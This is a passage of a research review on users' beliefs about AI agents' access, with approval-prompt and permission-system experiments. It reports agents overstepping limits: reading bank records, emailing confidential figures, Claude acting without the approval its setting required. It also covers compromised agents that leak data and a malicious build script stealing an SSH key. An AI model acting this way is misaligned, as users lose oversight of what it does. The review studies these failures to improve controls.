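All of this evidence comes from what people chose to write. Ma and colleagues had no independent record of what the agents did or how their owners had configured them.

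### What people forget, and what agents get wrong about themselves

Forum posts are a poor guide to how common an experience is. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways agents fail their users. They then asked 73 experienced users to describe a failure of their own. Only 36 described a specific case, and together the answers covered 14 of the 23.

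Next, each participant read short scenarios illustrating five of the types and said whether they had experienced anything similar. This time, every type was reported by at least one participant. The scenarios made the clearest difference for excessive flattery, which nobody had mentioned unprompted but 13 of the 16 people who read about it said they had experienced. How often participants recognised a type of failure in a scenario did not correlate with how often they had recalled it unprompted or with how often it appeared on Reddit.

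A vivid scenario may wrongly persuade people that something similar once happened to them. But the difference between answers to scenarios and answers to open questions is large enough to make open questions about surprising access look unreliable. A user asked "Has your agent ever reached something you didn't expect?" might say no and then recognise three cases on a list.

Participants still rarely reported some types of failure when given scenarios. Only one of 14 people had known an agent to expose private information, and five of 17 had known one to get around a security control. Participants also thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice, so the low numbers could mean either that these failures are rare or that users rarely find out about them.

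Mittal and colleagues also found that the agent's own answers were a source of false beliefs, one that phone apps mostly lacked. One Claude user complained that the agent said it couldn't email anyone, although it had a Gmail connector. The researchers classed 204 of 6,623 reported failures (3.1%) as misstatements about an agent's tools or abilities, but they relied on users' accounts and didn't test the agents. Still, asking the agent is an obvious way to check what it can do, and a user who believes a wrong answer may end up less well informed than if they hadn't asked.

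### Beliefs among users of web agents

Some users appear to overestimate what agents can reach. For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China, 14 of them men, who had used agents that operate websites and other software through the screen. Many had no clear idea of what data the agents collected or shared. The researchers report that some "mistakenly believed" that agents could collect internal company files stored on their laptops.

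Whether that belief is mistaken depends on the agent. OpenAI's Operator worked in a remote browser, so an Operator user who believed this would be wrongly assuming access. An agent installed on the laptop might well be able to read the files. The participants had used a variety of products, including some they had developed themselves, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare any participant's beliefs with what that participant's agent could reach.

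Users can also easily underestimate what web agents can access. Many of these agents read a page's underlying code, which can contain personal information that doesn't appear on the screen. A user who watches the agent closely but assumes it sees the same page they do would miss this.

Some participants took precautions without knowing exactly what the agent could reach. One cleared their browsing history and session data so the agent would find little, and another used agents on a home computer to keep them separate from other things. Such steps can reduce what an agent can access even if the user's beliefs about its access are wrong. Zhang and colleagues then tested an add-on that hides personal information from web agents, but its 14 users only rated and discussed it, so the trial doesn't show whether their beliefs became more accurate.

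First-time users had more basic misunderstandings. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), Shome, Krishnan and Das watched 31 people who had never used an agent try Operator and a similar agent, Manus. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, chosen from planning a holiday, making slides and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional growth. Both agents worked on a remote computer that the user could watch and take over.

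Operator repeatedly asked people making slides to press "Take Over" and sign in to Google Slides. Some had expected it to make the slides without outside software and thought it was asking them to do the work. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". Operator was in fact asking for access, since signing in would have let it work inside the person's Google account. Another participant was unwilling to hand over their Google account details.

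People also misunderstood why an agent had stopped. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, and many didn't realise that anything had failed. Some blamed the security settings on their own computer. They may have thought Operator was running on that computer, when it was running elsewhere.

Participants nevertheless liked the agents, and average usability ratings mostly ranged from "good" to "excellent". People can evidently enjoy using an agent without accurately understanding how it works. Shome and colleagues studied usability and didn't ask people to list what the agents could reach, so their study doesn't show how often users are wrong about access. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT, and people with months of experience may make different mistakes.

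### Noticing that an agent has gone wrong

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested what people notice as well as asking what they think. They recruited 303 people through a website for paid research, most of whom used AI frequently and had a university degree. Each person did three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or planning a trip. An agent helped with every task, but the researchers had tampered with it so that it gave misleading results or leaked private information.

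Participants saw one of three kinds of warning: a single notice at the start (the mildest), a small reminder beside every response, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

The published text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its tables show groups of 183, 60 and 60. The percentages fit the table sizes if each person's three tasks are counted separately, so the counts below use that method.

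| Warning | Tasks where people noticed something | Technical experts | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 47 of 549 (8.6%) | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside each response | 36 of 180 (20.0%) | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 45 of 180 (25.0%) | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Correctly identifying the problem was harder. The rate was 2.7% with the single notice and 17.2% with the alert.

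Stronger warnings appear to have helped, but people still noticed nothing in three quarters of the tasks with an alert. Some of those who did notice may only have been repeating the alert. The unequal group sizes also seem inconsistent with Li and colleagues' statement that they assigned people at random to groups of similar size. Because every task involved a compromised agent, the study can't show how often people would have suspected an agent that was working normally.

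The alert's effect varied widely between tasks. In a web search task, noticing rose from 9.8% with the single notice to 50% with the alert, but in the email task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Li and colleagues suggest that a search result is easier to check than a mailbox. Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so one person's answer changes the alert rate by about five percentage points.

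With every kind of warning, experts noticed slightly less than other users. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts examined the quality of the agent's work but trusted the process behind it. The differences are small, though, and it is safer to conclude that expertise gave no visible protection. With the single notice, experts noticed something in about 14 of 207 tasks and other users in about 33 of 342, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

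Confidence made no meaningful difference either. Before the tasks, about three quarters of participants felt sure they could spot problems with AI, but the more confident participants noticed something 8.0% of the time and the less confident 8.9%. Spotting a compromised agent differs from knowing what an agent can access, but this result is another reason not to treat the 73.0% in Salerno and colleagues' survey as a sign of knowledge.

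Participants who missed the problem often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, apparently because they took the warnings as evidence of a well-protected system. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". A list of an agent's permissions might reassure users in the same way, so a study of such lists should measure users' knowledge and trust separately.

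Failing to notice an attack doesn't show what a user believed the agent could access. One user may know that an email agent can send and delete messages and still not see that it has done so. Another may never have looked in the sent folder because they thought the agent could only read messages. Li and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these cases.

### What the researchers could check

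None of these studies compared what users believed an agent could access with what it had been verified to have access to. Three had something else to check users' answers or behaviour against: a general judgement about agents, a recording of the session or a planted attack.

| Study | What it recorded | What the researchers could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Salerno and colleagues | Opinions and reported habits | Nothing |
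| Ma and colleagues | Users' own accounts | Nothing |
| Mittal and colleagues | Failures people recalled or recognised | Nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues (interviews) | Beliefs about data collection | Their general view of what agents can collect |
| Shome and colleagues | Comments and behaviour during tasks | Recordings of the sessions |
| Li and colleagues | Whether people noticed a problem | The attack they had planted |

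Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, came closest to a proper comparison between what users think an agent can access and what it can access, because they had set up the agent's access themselves. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw on a study machine for five everyday tasks. The agent could use folders of invented documents, a test email account and ordinary file tools. After each task, the students wrote down what had seemed most confusing or risky.

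All 20 students objected that OpenClaw had emailed a professor without showing them the message first, although the task was to draft and send one. One student admitted telling it to send the message but still expected it to stop for a review. That student objected to how the agent used its access, which doesn't suggest they thought it couldn't send email. Several students were uneasy that OpenClaw had read unrelated financial documents while looking for a tuition deadline.

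In a scheduling task, eight of the 20 students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file. This resembles a surprise score of 40%, but the true figure could be higher, since the students were describing only what bothered them most. It could also be lower, because some may have known that OpenClaw could save files and been surprised only that it hadn't told them. One student complained that it had created an extra file and "failed to mention" it. Pochampally and colleagues already knew whether OpenClaw could save files in that folder, so they could have distinguished the two kinds of surprise by asking the students that question beforehand.

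## Experiments in which people rule on a simulated assistant's requests

Researchers who build a simulated assistant write its requests themselves, so they know exactly what it asks for and whether the task needs it, which they can't learn from surveys or forum posts. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues studied which data people would share with such an assistant. Yan studied which actions people would let one take. Both experiments recorded people's decisions about requests they could read, which are good evidence of what people consent to but don't directly measure what they believe an assistant can access.

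### Requests for data the task didn't need

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and removed two for invalid responses. Participants imagined that they were training a personal assistant of the near future. Each of the 20 questions described a request, such as booking a flight, and the data and tool the assistant would use to carry it out. For each kind of data, participants chose one of four answers: always share it, share it but ask again next time, refuse but ask again next time, or never share it.

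To define which data a request needed, the researchers listed what 21 tools do and the data each one requires. A language model then wrote requests that users might make, and three researchers removed duplicates and grouped similar kinds of data. This produced 65 questions about eight areas of life, including travel, finance and health. In five of the 20 questions each person answered, the assistant also asked for data that the tools didn't need. Every question included a warning that this might happen, and the researchers had asked participants about privacy beforehand to make them more careful.

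A person can have good reasons to refuse data that a tool needs. For example, a traveller may prefer to type in a departure city rather than let the assistant read the phone's location. Participants withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time and passport information 54.0% of the time, and the researchers regard many such refusals as deliberate. Granting data that the task doesn't need is harder to defend, though some of it was fairly harmless. The most striking case was the name of a workspace in an app such as Slack, which participants shared unnecessarily 88.9% of the time.

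Only 3.0% of participants never granted unneeded data, and nobody made the right decision on every request. The researchers report that 90% of participants overshared on at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. But 18.7% of participants got at least 90% of their decisions right, so they overshared on at most 10%. The oversharing and accuracy rates therefore can't both be shares of the same requests.

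Participants also selected the data they thought the assistant would need, which let the researchers separate grants based on a mistake from other grants.

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Always share | Share this time | Refuse this time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 41.8% | 47.1% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.1% | 36.0% | 15.2% | 17.7% |
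| No | Yes | 30.2% | 48.2% | 12.0% | 9.5% |
| No | No | 16.6% | 21.0% | 21.1% | 41.4% |

When people wrongly thought data was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time. When they correctly recognised that it wasn't needed, they still shared it about 38% of the time, and in 16.6% of cases they told the assistant to keep sharing it without asking. The overall sharing rate for unneeded data must lie between 38% and 78%, depending on how often people were mistaken.

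False beliefs about which data the task required plausibly explain much of the oversharing, but a good deal of it happened without them. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the two rates may also overstate what correcting people would achieve, because people may not have minded sharing the kinds of data they wrongly thought necessary. These false beliefs were only about what the task required, since every participant could see which data the assistant was asking for.

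### When the assistant asks for too much

Participants refused more firmly on questions where the assistant made the mistake of including unneeded data. On those questions, 78.8% chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68.0% on questions that involved only needed data. For "always share", the figures were 74.4% and 82.8%. Only five of the 20 questions contained a mistake, so participants had fewer chances to choose any particular answer on them. That could explain some of the drop in "always share", but it makes the increase in "never share" more convincing.

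Wu and colleagues conclude that people become less willing to grant permissions when an agent makes mistakes. A simpler explanation is that people refused to share data they could see was unneeded, as a careful person should. The comparison is between two kinds of question, so it can't show whether a mistake made people warier of the assistant's later requests.

### A model that predicts the user's answer

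An assistant that asked about every piece of data would interrupt people constantly, so Wu and colleagues built a model that predicts what a user would decide. People were often consistent, which suggested this might work. In entertainment and smart-home questions, about 85% of participants either allowed all the data or refused all of it, although only 32% to 44% did for shopping, finance and travel. Different people also tended to give similar answers to the same request.

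The model combines two methods:

1. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, compares the user's past decisions with other people's. It represents every user and every request as a list of numbers, and a high score for a pair means that the user would probably grant the request.
2. The system keeps only the predictions in which this method is most confident, which cover 35.0% of requests. Adding the less certain ones made the final results worse.
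3. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives these predictions as examples. It also receives the user's past decisions, age group, education and gender, and what the user has said about AI and privacy.
4. For a new request, the language model answers "allow" or "deny" and states how confident it is.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tests its system on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants. The researchers hid a fifth of the questions at a time and had the system predict the answers from the rest. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time. The paper also reports how accuracy depended on the number of past queries the model could learn from.

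| Past queries available per user | Correct predictions | Refusals wrongly predicted as grants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% | 18.7% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

Participants had granted 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so a program that always predicted "allow" would have been right 69.3% of the time. With no history, the model did slightly worse than that, though it correctly predicted most refusals, while the simple program would have missed them all. With a full history it did clearly better, but it would still have shared data in about 15% of the cases where the user had said never to share it.

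When the system acted only on its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, leaving the user to decide the rest. The predictions were all correct for 12.7% of users, but only 49.0% were correct for one user whose decisions differed sharply from one area of life to another. Accuracy was low for some of the most sensitive data, including payment details (59.1%) and personal identification numbers (61.9%). Most of these errors were refusals of data that the user would have shared, which is safer than sharing data that the user would have refused.

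The test left out every answer in which the participant wanted the assistant to ask again. Such answers made up about 55% of decisions about needed data, so the 85.1% measures how well the model predicts people who have already made up their minds. The model can indicate that a user would want to be asked only by reporting low confidence.

### Learning people's mistakes

The model is scored as correct when it matches the user's decision, whether or not that decision was sensible. If a user always shares everything, including data that no task needs, a model that copies this habit gets a perfect score. An assistant trained on that user's history could keep granting the same unnecessary access, and the user would no longer see the requests that might make them reconsider.

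It is unclear how much this affected the published result. Wu and colleagues say they considered only needed data, except when analysing oversharing and the assistant's mistakes. If that applies to the model, it had few mistaken grants to learn from. But its accuracy would then not measure how it responds when a badly designed or malicious tool asks for data it doesn't need, which is when a user most needs protection.

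A history of approvals from everyday use may be a worse guide to what users want than the answers participants gave in the experiment. Salerno and colleagues heard from software practitioners who approved requests because they were tired of them or had a deadline. One often approved them without much thought while rushing to finish something. The researchers argue that repeatedly clicking "allow" shouldn't by itself count as evidence that a user wants the system to make the same decision in future. Michael and Roesner raise a related concern about two other proposed systems, which turn a single decision into a lasting policy and give users no way to prevent or undo this.

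Wu and colleagues accept that a finished system would need to let users revoke permissions, correct its mistakes and decide uncertain cases themselves. These controls would help when the model's predictions are uncertain. They would help less when a user has made the same mistake many times, because the model is likely to predict that mistake with high confidence.

### A day with seven actions nobody asked for

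Yan compared ways of making decisions that are already common in real products. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works and 14 let someone specify policies in advance.

In August 2026, Yan used UserTesting, a company that pays people to try out products, to recruit US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Of the 121 participants, 113 remained after Yan applied exclusion criteria set in advance. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through a day in which it organized their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for these goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions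 to help with a travel budget.

One group received an approval prompt for all 18 actions. A second group had automated review. A model had judged each action once before the study began, allowing eight and passing the other ten to the participant. The third group first set standing rules for four categories of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each category, participants chose whether the assistant should act automatically ("allow"), ask first ("ask") or never act ("never").

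Yan based the categories on a collection of 538 real tools. They separate tools by what they do, how sensitive their data is, and whether they affect other people, money or the physical world. Treating sensitivity separately matters because reading is usually harmless, but reading a bank record isn't. The categories are meant to spare users from learning tool names, since one rule about deleting covers emails, files and calendar events. Five necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fit no category and ran automatically in this group.

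| | Approval prompts | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates that the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval prompts (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from approval prompts remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants let 94.1% of the necessary actions run with approval prompts and 96.9% with automated review, and the figure was also high with standing rules, so they weren't blocking overreach simply by refusing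 everything.

Under automated review, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participant and approved none itself. The 53.9% therefore measures how well people judged the requests they received, and a model that missed some overreach would have done worse. The result is closer to a test of showing people ten prompts instead of 18, which didn't make them noticeably more selective.

### Rules that mostly said "ask"

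Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 standing rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Nearly half of them (16 of 35) chose "ask" for all four categories. Under most of the rules, participants therefore still had to make the decision later in the day.

The 35 participants each had seven chances to block an overreach action, or 245 in total. "Never" rules stopped 31 actions and "allow" rules let 15 run. "Ask" rules produced prompts for the remaining 199, of which participants approved 133 and denied 66. In all, 148 overreach actions went ahead, and participants had approved 90% of them when prompted.

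The difference between the groups therefore came mostly from how people answered prompts, and little of it came from the "allow" rules themselves. Participants who were prompted for everything approved 40.3% of the overreach they saw, compared with 66.8% for those with standing rules. If the standing-rules group had approved prompts at the lower rate, it would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly the same as the group with no rules.

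| Overreach action | Approved with approval prompts | Approved with automated review | Approved with standing rules set to "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
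| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The last column somewhat exaggerates how permissive that group was. People who had chosen "never" for private information, for example, saw no prompt about private messages, so the more willing participants answered it. But this can't explain the overall result, because the 39.6% includes everything that "never" rules blocked. Among all 35 participants, the assistant read private messages in 19 cases (54%), still well above the 35% in the approval-prompt group.

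Fatigue from repeated prompts is also an unlikely explanation. People with standing rules answered far fewer prompts than those who had to approve every action, and only about one more on average than those with automated review. Yet they approved a larger share of the overreach they saw than either of the other groups. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risks, and that whatever still reached them was probably fine. This is a guess, because Yan didn't collect people's reasons.

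The breadth of the categories accounts for about half of the "ask" rules. Three of the four categories included both necessary actions and overreach, so a "never delete" rule would also have stopped the assistant from removing a duplicate itinerary. Before the task, participants had judged two example actions in each category. In 66 of 140 cases they gave different answers to the two, and 53 of those cases led to "ask" rules. Most of the other "ask" rules, 51 in all, came from people who had wanted the assistant to ask in both examples, and these reflect a settled wish to decide case by case.

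People often want to be asked again even when a request is specific rather than a broad category. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, each question named the specific data and tool, and more than half of the answers about data the task needed also asked the assistant to check again next time. Yan suggests that an assistant could learn from repeated answers and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one particular person. The user could then reject a pattern that came from carelessness, which Wu and colleagues' model doesn't allow.

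Participants with standing rules felt about as much in control as the others. Their ratings of effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the system didn't differ reliably either. With groups this small, a modest difference could have gone undetected, but nothing in the ratings suggests people noticed that much more overreach was getting through. A company that judged its permission screens by asking users how much control they felt would have missed the problem.

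### Scripted actions, small groups and late recruits

The bank account, messages and money in the simulated day were imaginary, so a person who would refuse to let an assistant read real messages might approve it in an 11-minute test. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, including how many prompts appeared and whether people had thought about categories beforehand, so the experiment can't show which feature caused the difference in results.

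Some of the seven overreach actions are less clearly overreach than others. Of the 109 people prompted about calling the airport, 98 approved the call. They may have thought it was a sensible part of catching a flight, in which case they disagreed with Yan about what the task included. Leaving this action out lowers the approval rate to 32% with approval prompts, 40% with automated review and 61% with standing rules, but the pattern remains.

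Recruitment is a more serious weakness. Yan at first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group because it was small. In the original random sample of 94, only 16 people had standing rules. They blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than people with approval prompts, so the later recruits didn't cause the difference.

But the imbalance in the original sample is a little worrying. If everyone had an equal chance of getting each design, about 31 of the 94 people should have had standing rules, and a number as low as 16 would be very unlikely. More people may have given up on the version that began with an extra step. If so, the people who stayed may have differed from the other two groups in patience or caution, and random assignment at the start can't correct for that.

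### Turning the categories into enforced rules

In the experiment, Yan assigned every action to its category by hand. A real assistant regularly encounters new tools, so Yan also built a program that sits between the assistant and its tools. When the assistant discovers a tool, a language model reads the tool's name, description and inputs, then labels its possible consequences. The program applies the user's rules whenever the assistant tries to use the tool.

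Yan tested the labels on 100 tools that hadn't been used to refine the instructions. The model's main label matched the human reviewers' for 90.0% of the tools, but its full set of labels matched for only 69.0%. In a simulation, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced the share missed to 11% but caused more unnecessary interruptions. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, the action label varied for five of them.

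These errors could give users false beliefs about access. A user who had chosen "never" for deletions would reasonably think the assistant couldn't delete anything, but it could still do so through a mislabelled tool. This would be unrecognised access, and the permission screen would have encouraged the mistake. Yan concludes that the labels aren't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on their own. The tests didn't include tools whose makers had deliberately disguised what they do.

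### Consent and mistaken belief

Anyone who reads a prompt before approving it knows what the assistant is about to do, so people in both experiments may have knowingly approved overreach or unneeded data because they thought it useful or harmless. Neither experiment measured beforehand what people thought the assistant could access, so we can't calculate a miss rate from either.

Some of Yan's participants evidently changed their minds, or cared less than they had said. Before the task, they had answered questions such as whether an assistant should look through their financial accounts unasked. In 56 cases, a person answered "never", later chose an "ask" rule for that category, and then received a prompt about the same kind of action. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. Ignorance of what the assistant could do is a poor explanation for these approvals, because these people had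 already considered the possibility and rejected it.

The plain descriptions probably helped people more than many real prompts would. They may partly explain why participants with approval prompts blocked 59.6% of overreach while Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, though the tasks were very different. An accurate description can also leave out the fact that matters. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another.

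*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on such cases that scored comprehension as well as decisions. In the main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a short prompt gives no sign that the attachment breaks the user's rule.

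Eighty volunteers each ruled on 12 requests, half of which broke a stated restriction. Twenty volunteers used each of the four versions of the approval screen.

| What the screen contained | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension answers correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 seconds |
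| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to state the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The arrangement made no difference when the violation depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. Half the requests participants saw were harmful, which would be unusual in ordinary use and probably kept them more alert.

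People who saw only the short description could not know what report.csv contained, so many of their approvals were honest mistakes about what the action would do. Yan's fully described actions were much less likely to produce such mistakes. The 24.2% of harmful requests that people still approved on the best screen are harder to interpret, because Hossain and colleagues report comprehension and approvals as separate averages. Some of the people who approved these requests may have misunderstood them, while others may have understood the consequence and accepted it.

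## Agent permission screens that show scope and effects

Commercial agents' approval screens usually show much less than the fullest one that Hossain and colleagues tested. They often don't make clear how far a permission extends or how long it lasts, and they typically show a command without its effects. Two research prototypes, ConLeash and YoloFS, are designed to supply this missing information.

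### What commercial agents leave out

Michael and Roesner compared the five commercial agents they tested with 21 permission systems that researchers and developers had proposed since 2024. For each one, they asked how users state what they want, how the system turns this into a rule, and what enforces the rule.

Twelve of the proposals try to save users effort, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the task. Eleven express rules in a formal notation, and 12 enforce them through ordinary code or the user's own decisions instead of a model's judgement, but no proposal does all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow changes only between sessions.

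The commercial agents mostly offered a few fixed choices. Claude's were "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes acted without asking, as when it created the email draft. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this behavior at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. No setting guaranteed that Claude would ask every time. Even a user who knew exactly what Claude could do could take "Needs approval" literally and wrongly expect Claude to always ask first.

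When Claude Cowork requested permission to delete files, a notice misleadingly suggested that starting a new task would end the permission, but the old task kept it. Codex disclosed automated review more clearly, with a separate setting that was off by default. Once turned on, it applied to every tool in the session, so users couldn't have a model review file edits while approving emails themselves.

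Michael and Roesner think products do better than the proposals at letting users change permissions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, however, found that 16 of 21 production systems let users set boundaries, but only two let users narrow them later. The two papers may be counting different things. It is easier to offer a settings menu where users can switch a connector to "Blocked" than a way to take back one of 30 "always allow" clicks mid-session.

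These products also change quickly. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance in ChatGPT's chat mode, but OpenAI now offers this for some apps. The researchers explored the products themselves, so their survey shows which screens could mislead people but not how many people those screens misled.

### One build command on three screens

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a command whose text reveals little about what it does. An agent runs "cargo build", which programmers routinely use to turn Rust source code into a working program. The command can also run scripts that come with outside packages. In this example, a malicious package's script reads the user's SSH key, which can be used to log in to other computers. The script also changes a settings file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal.

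The table shows what a user could learn from three kinds of screen.

| The screen shows | What appears in this case | What the user still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The command text | "cargo build" | That a package's script will run, and which files it will touch |
| The boundary of the permission | Run commands in the project folder, once or from now on | Whether the script will stay inside the folder |
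| The files read or changed | A request to read the SSH key, then a list of changed files | Whether the script sent project files over the internet |

A user could read the command carefully and still approve it, because the request is for an ordinary build. To see what the build would do, the user would also have to inspect the package's script.

How much the boundary screen helps depends on what enforces the boundary. If the operating system enforces it, the script can't open a key outside the project folder. If a program only checks the agent's request before passing it on, then once the script starts, it can access anything the user's account can. The screen could show the same words in both cases, even though the script's actual access is very different.

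The file screen shows the key's path when the script tries to open it. A user who knows nothing about Rust could still wonder why a build needs a login key, but only if they recognised the file from a path such as "~/.ssh/id_rsa".

### ConLeash: permission within a boundary

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. "Always allow" usually approves an MCP tool by name, whatever the agent does with it. A user who chooses "Always allow" for a search tool so that the agent can find prices in a sales folder also lets the agent search their entire home folder.

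Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, designed ConLeash to attach permissions to a boundary instead. It sits between the agent and its tools and describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does to it. A permission has the same four properties, and it covers a call only if it covers every one of them:

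call ⊑ permission ⇔ source ⊑ source′, destination ⊑ destination′, sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effects ⊑ effects′

The symbol ⊑ means "falls within", and terms marked ′ refer to the permission. For example, a file falls within its folder, and reading falls within a permission to read and write. Permission to read ordinary files in a project therefore covers the next ordinary file, but it doesn't cover a password file in the same folder or let the agent delete anything.

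When a call isn't covered, ConLeash offers the user a choice of narrower and wider boundaries. For a file called utils.py, these might be that file, its folder or all the source code. For an email with an attachment, the options limit both the folder the attachment comes from and the people who can receive it. Later calls inside the chosen boundary run without a prompt, and ConLeash asks again when a call goes outside it.

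Users can also set absolute limits in their own words, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". A language model translates calls and limits into a form that ordinary code can compare predictably, though the model can make mistakes in the translation.

In the build example, ConLeash would detect that the agent was about to run a command, but not which files the package's script would open. It treats the output of any such command as sensitive, which may stop the agent from sending that output elsewhere. But ConLeash checks only the agent's tool calls, so it wouldn't detect the script itself reading the key or sending it out.

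### What 16 people did with ConLeash

The researchers tested ConLeash with 16 people, nine of whom used AI agents at least daily. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away.

Each participant did three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary screen offering "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". The researchers varied the order and which tasks went with which screen. In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond the request. In one of these, it emailed a project update to a client as asked, then sent confidential revenue figures to two outside contractors. All six tasks replayed recorded tool calls, so no live agent responded to participants' decisions.

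With ConLeash, participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% on the ordinary screen, but ConLeash's permission was narrower because it applied only within a boundary. ConLeash also let 41.9% of tool calls run without a prompt because they fell within a boundary the participant had already approved. The researchers don't give a matching figure for the ordinary screen, where "Always Allow" also removes prompts, so it is unclear how many interruptions ConLeash saved.

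Afterwards, participants rated four statements about each screen from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Median with ConLeash | Median with ordinary screen |
|---|---|---|
| I understood what I was authorising | 5 | 4 |
| The prompts were not overly disruptive | 4 | 3 |
| I could decide quickly | 4 | 3 |
| I felt comfortable that later actions stayed within what I intended | 5 | 3 |

The largest difference was in confidence about scope, and it was statistically significant even in this small group (p < 0.001, one-sided). Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

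The participants rated their own confidence, and nobody tested whether it was justified. Someone who had allowed commands in the project folder might give the top score for comfort and still be wrong about the build script. The researchers could easily have tested this directly by listing several files after each "always allow" and asking which ones the agent could now read without requesting approval.

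The researchers came closer to measuring beliefs at the end of the session. They described four cases in which an "always allow" permission led to something the user hadn't intended, and in each case most participants said they hadn't expected it. This suggests that people underestimate how much the ordinary permission covers. However, the researchers didn't publish the exact percentages, and participants had just spent most of an hour with software designed to demonstrate the problem.

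One of the researchers also moderated every session by video call, which may have led participants to give favourable ratings and take more care than usual. Participants who habitually used "always allow" to dismiss prompts chose it for only about one decision in eight on the ordinary screen. The published results don't show how many of the unrequested actions people refused with each screen, so we can't tell whether ConLeash helped them stop the agent from overreaching.

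In three further tasks, people set a limit in their own words and then worked with a live agent. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 limits. The failures involved vague wording that many people would naturally use, such as "don't touch my photos". A user who typed that might wrongly believe the photos were protected.

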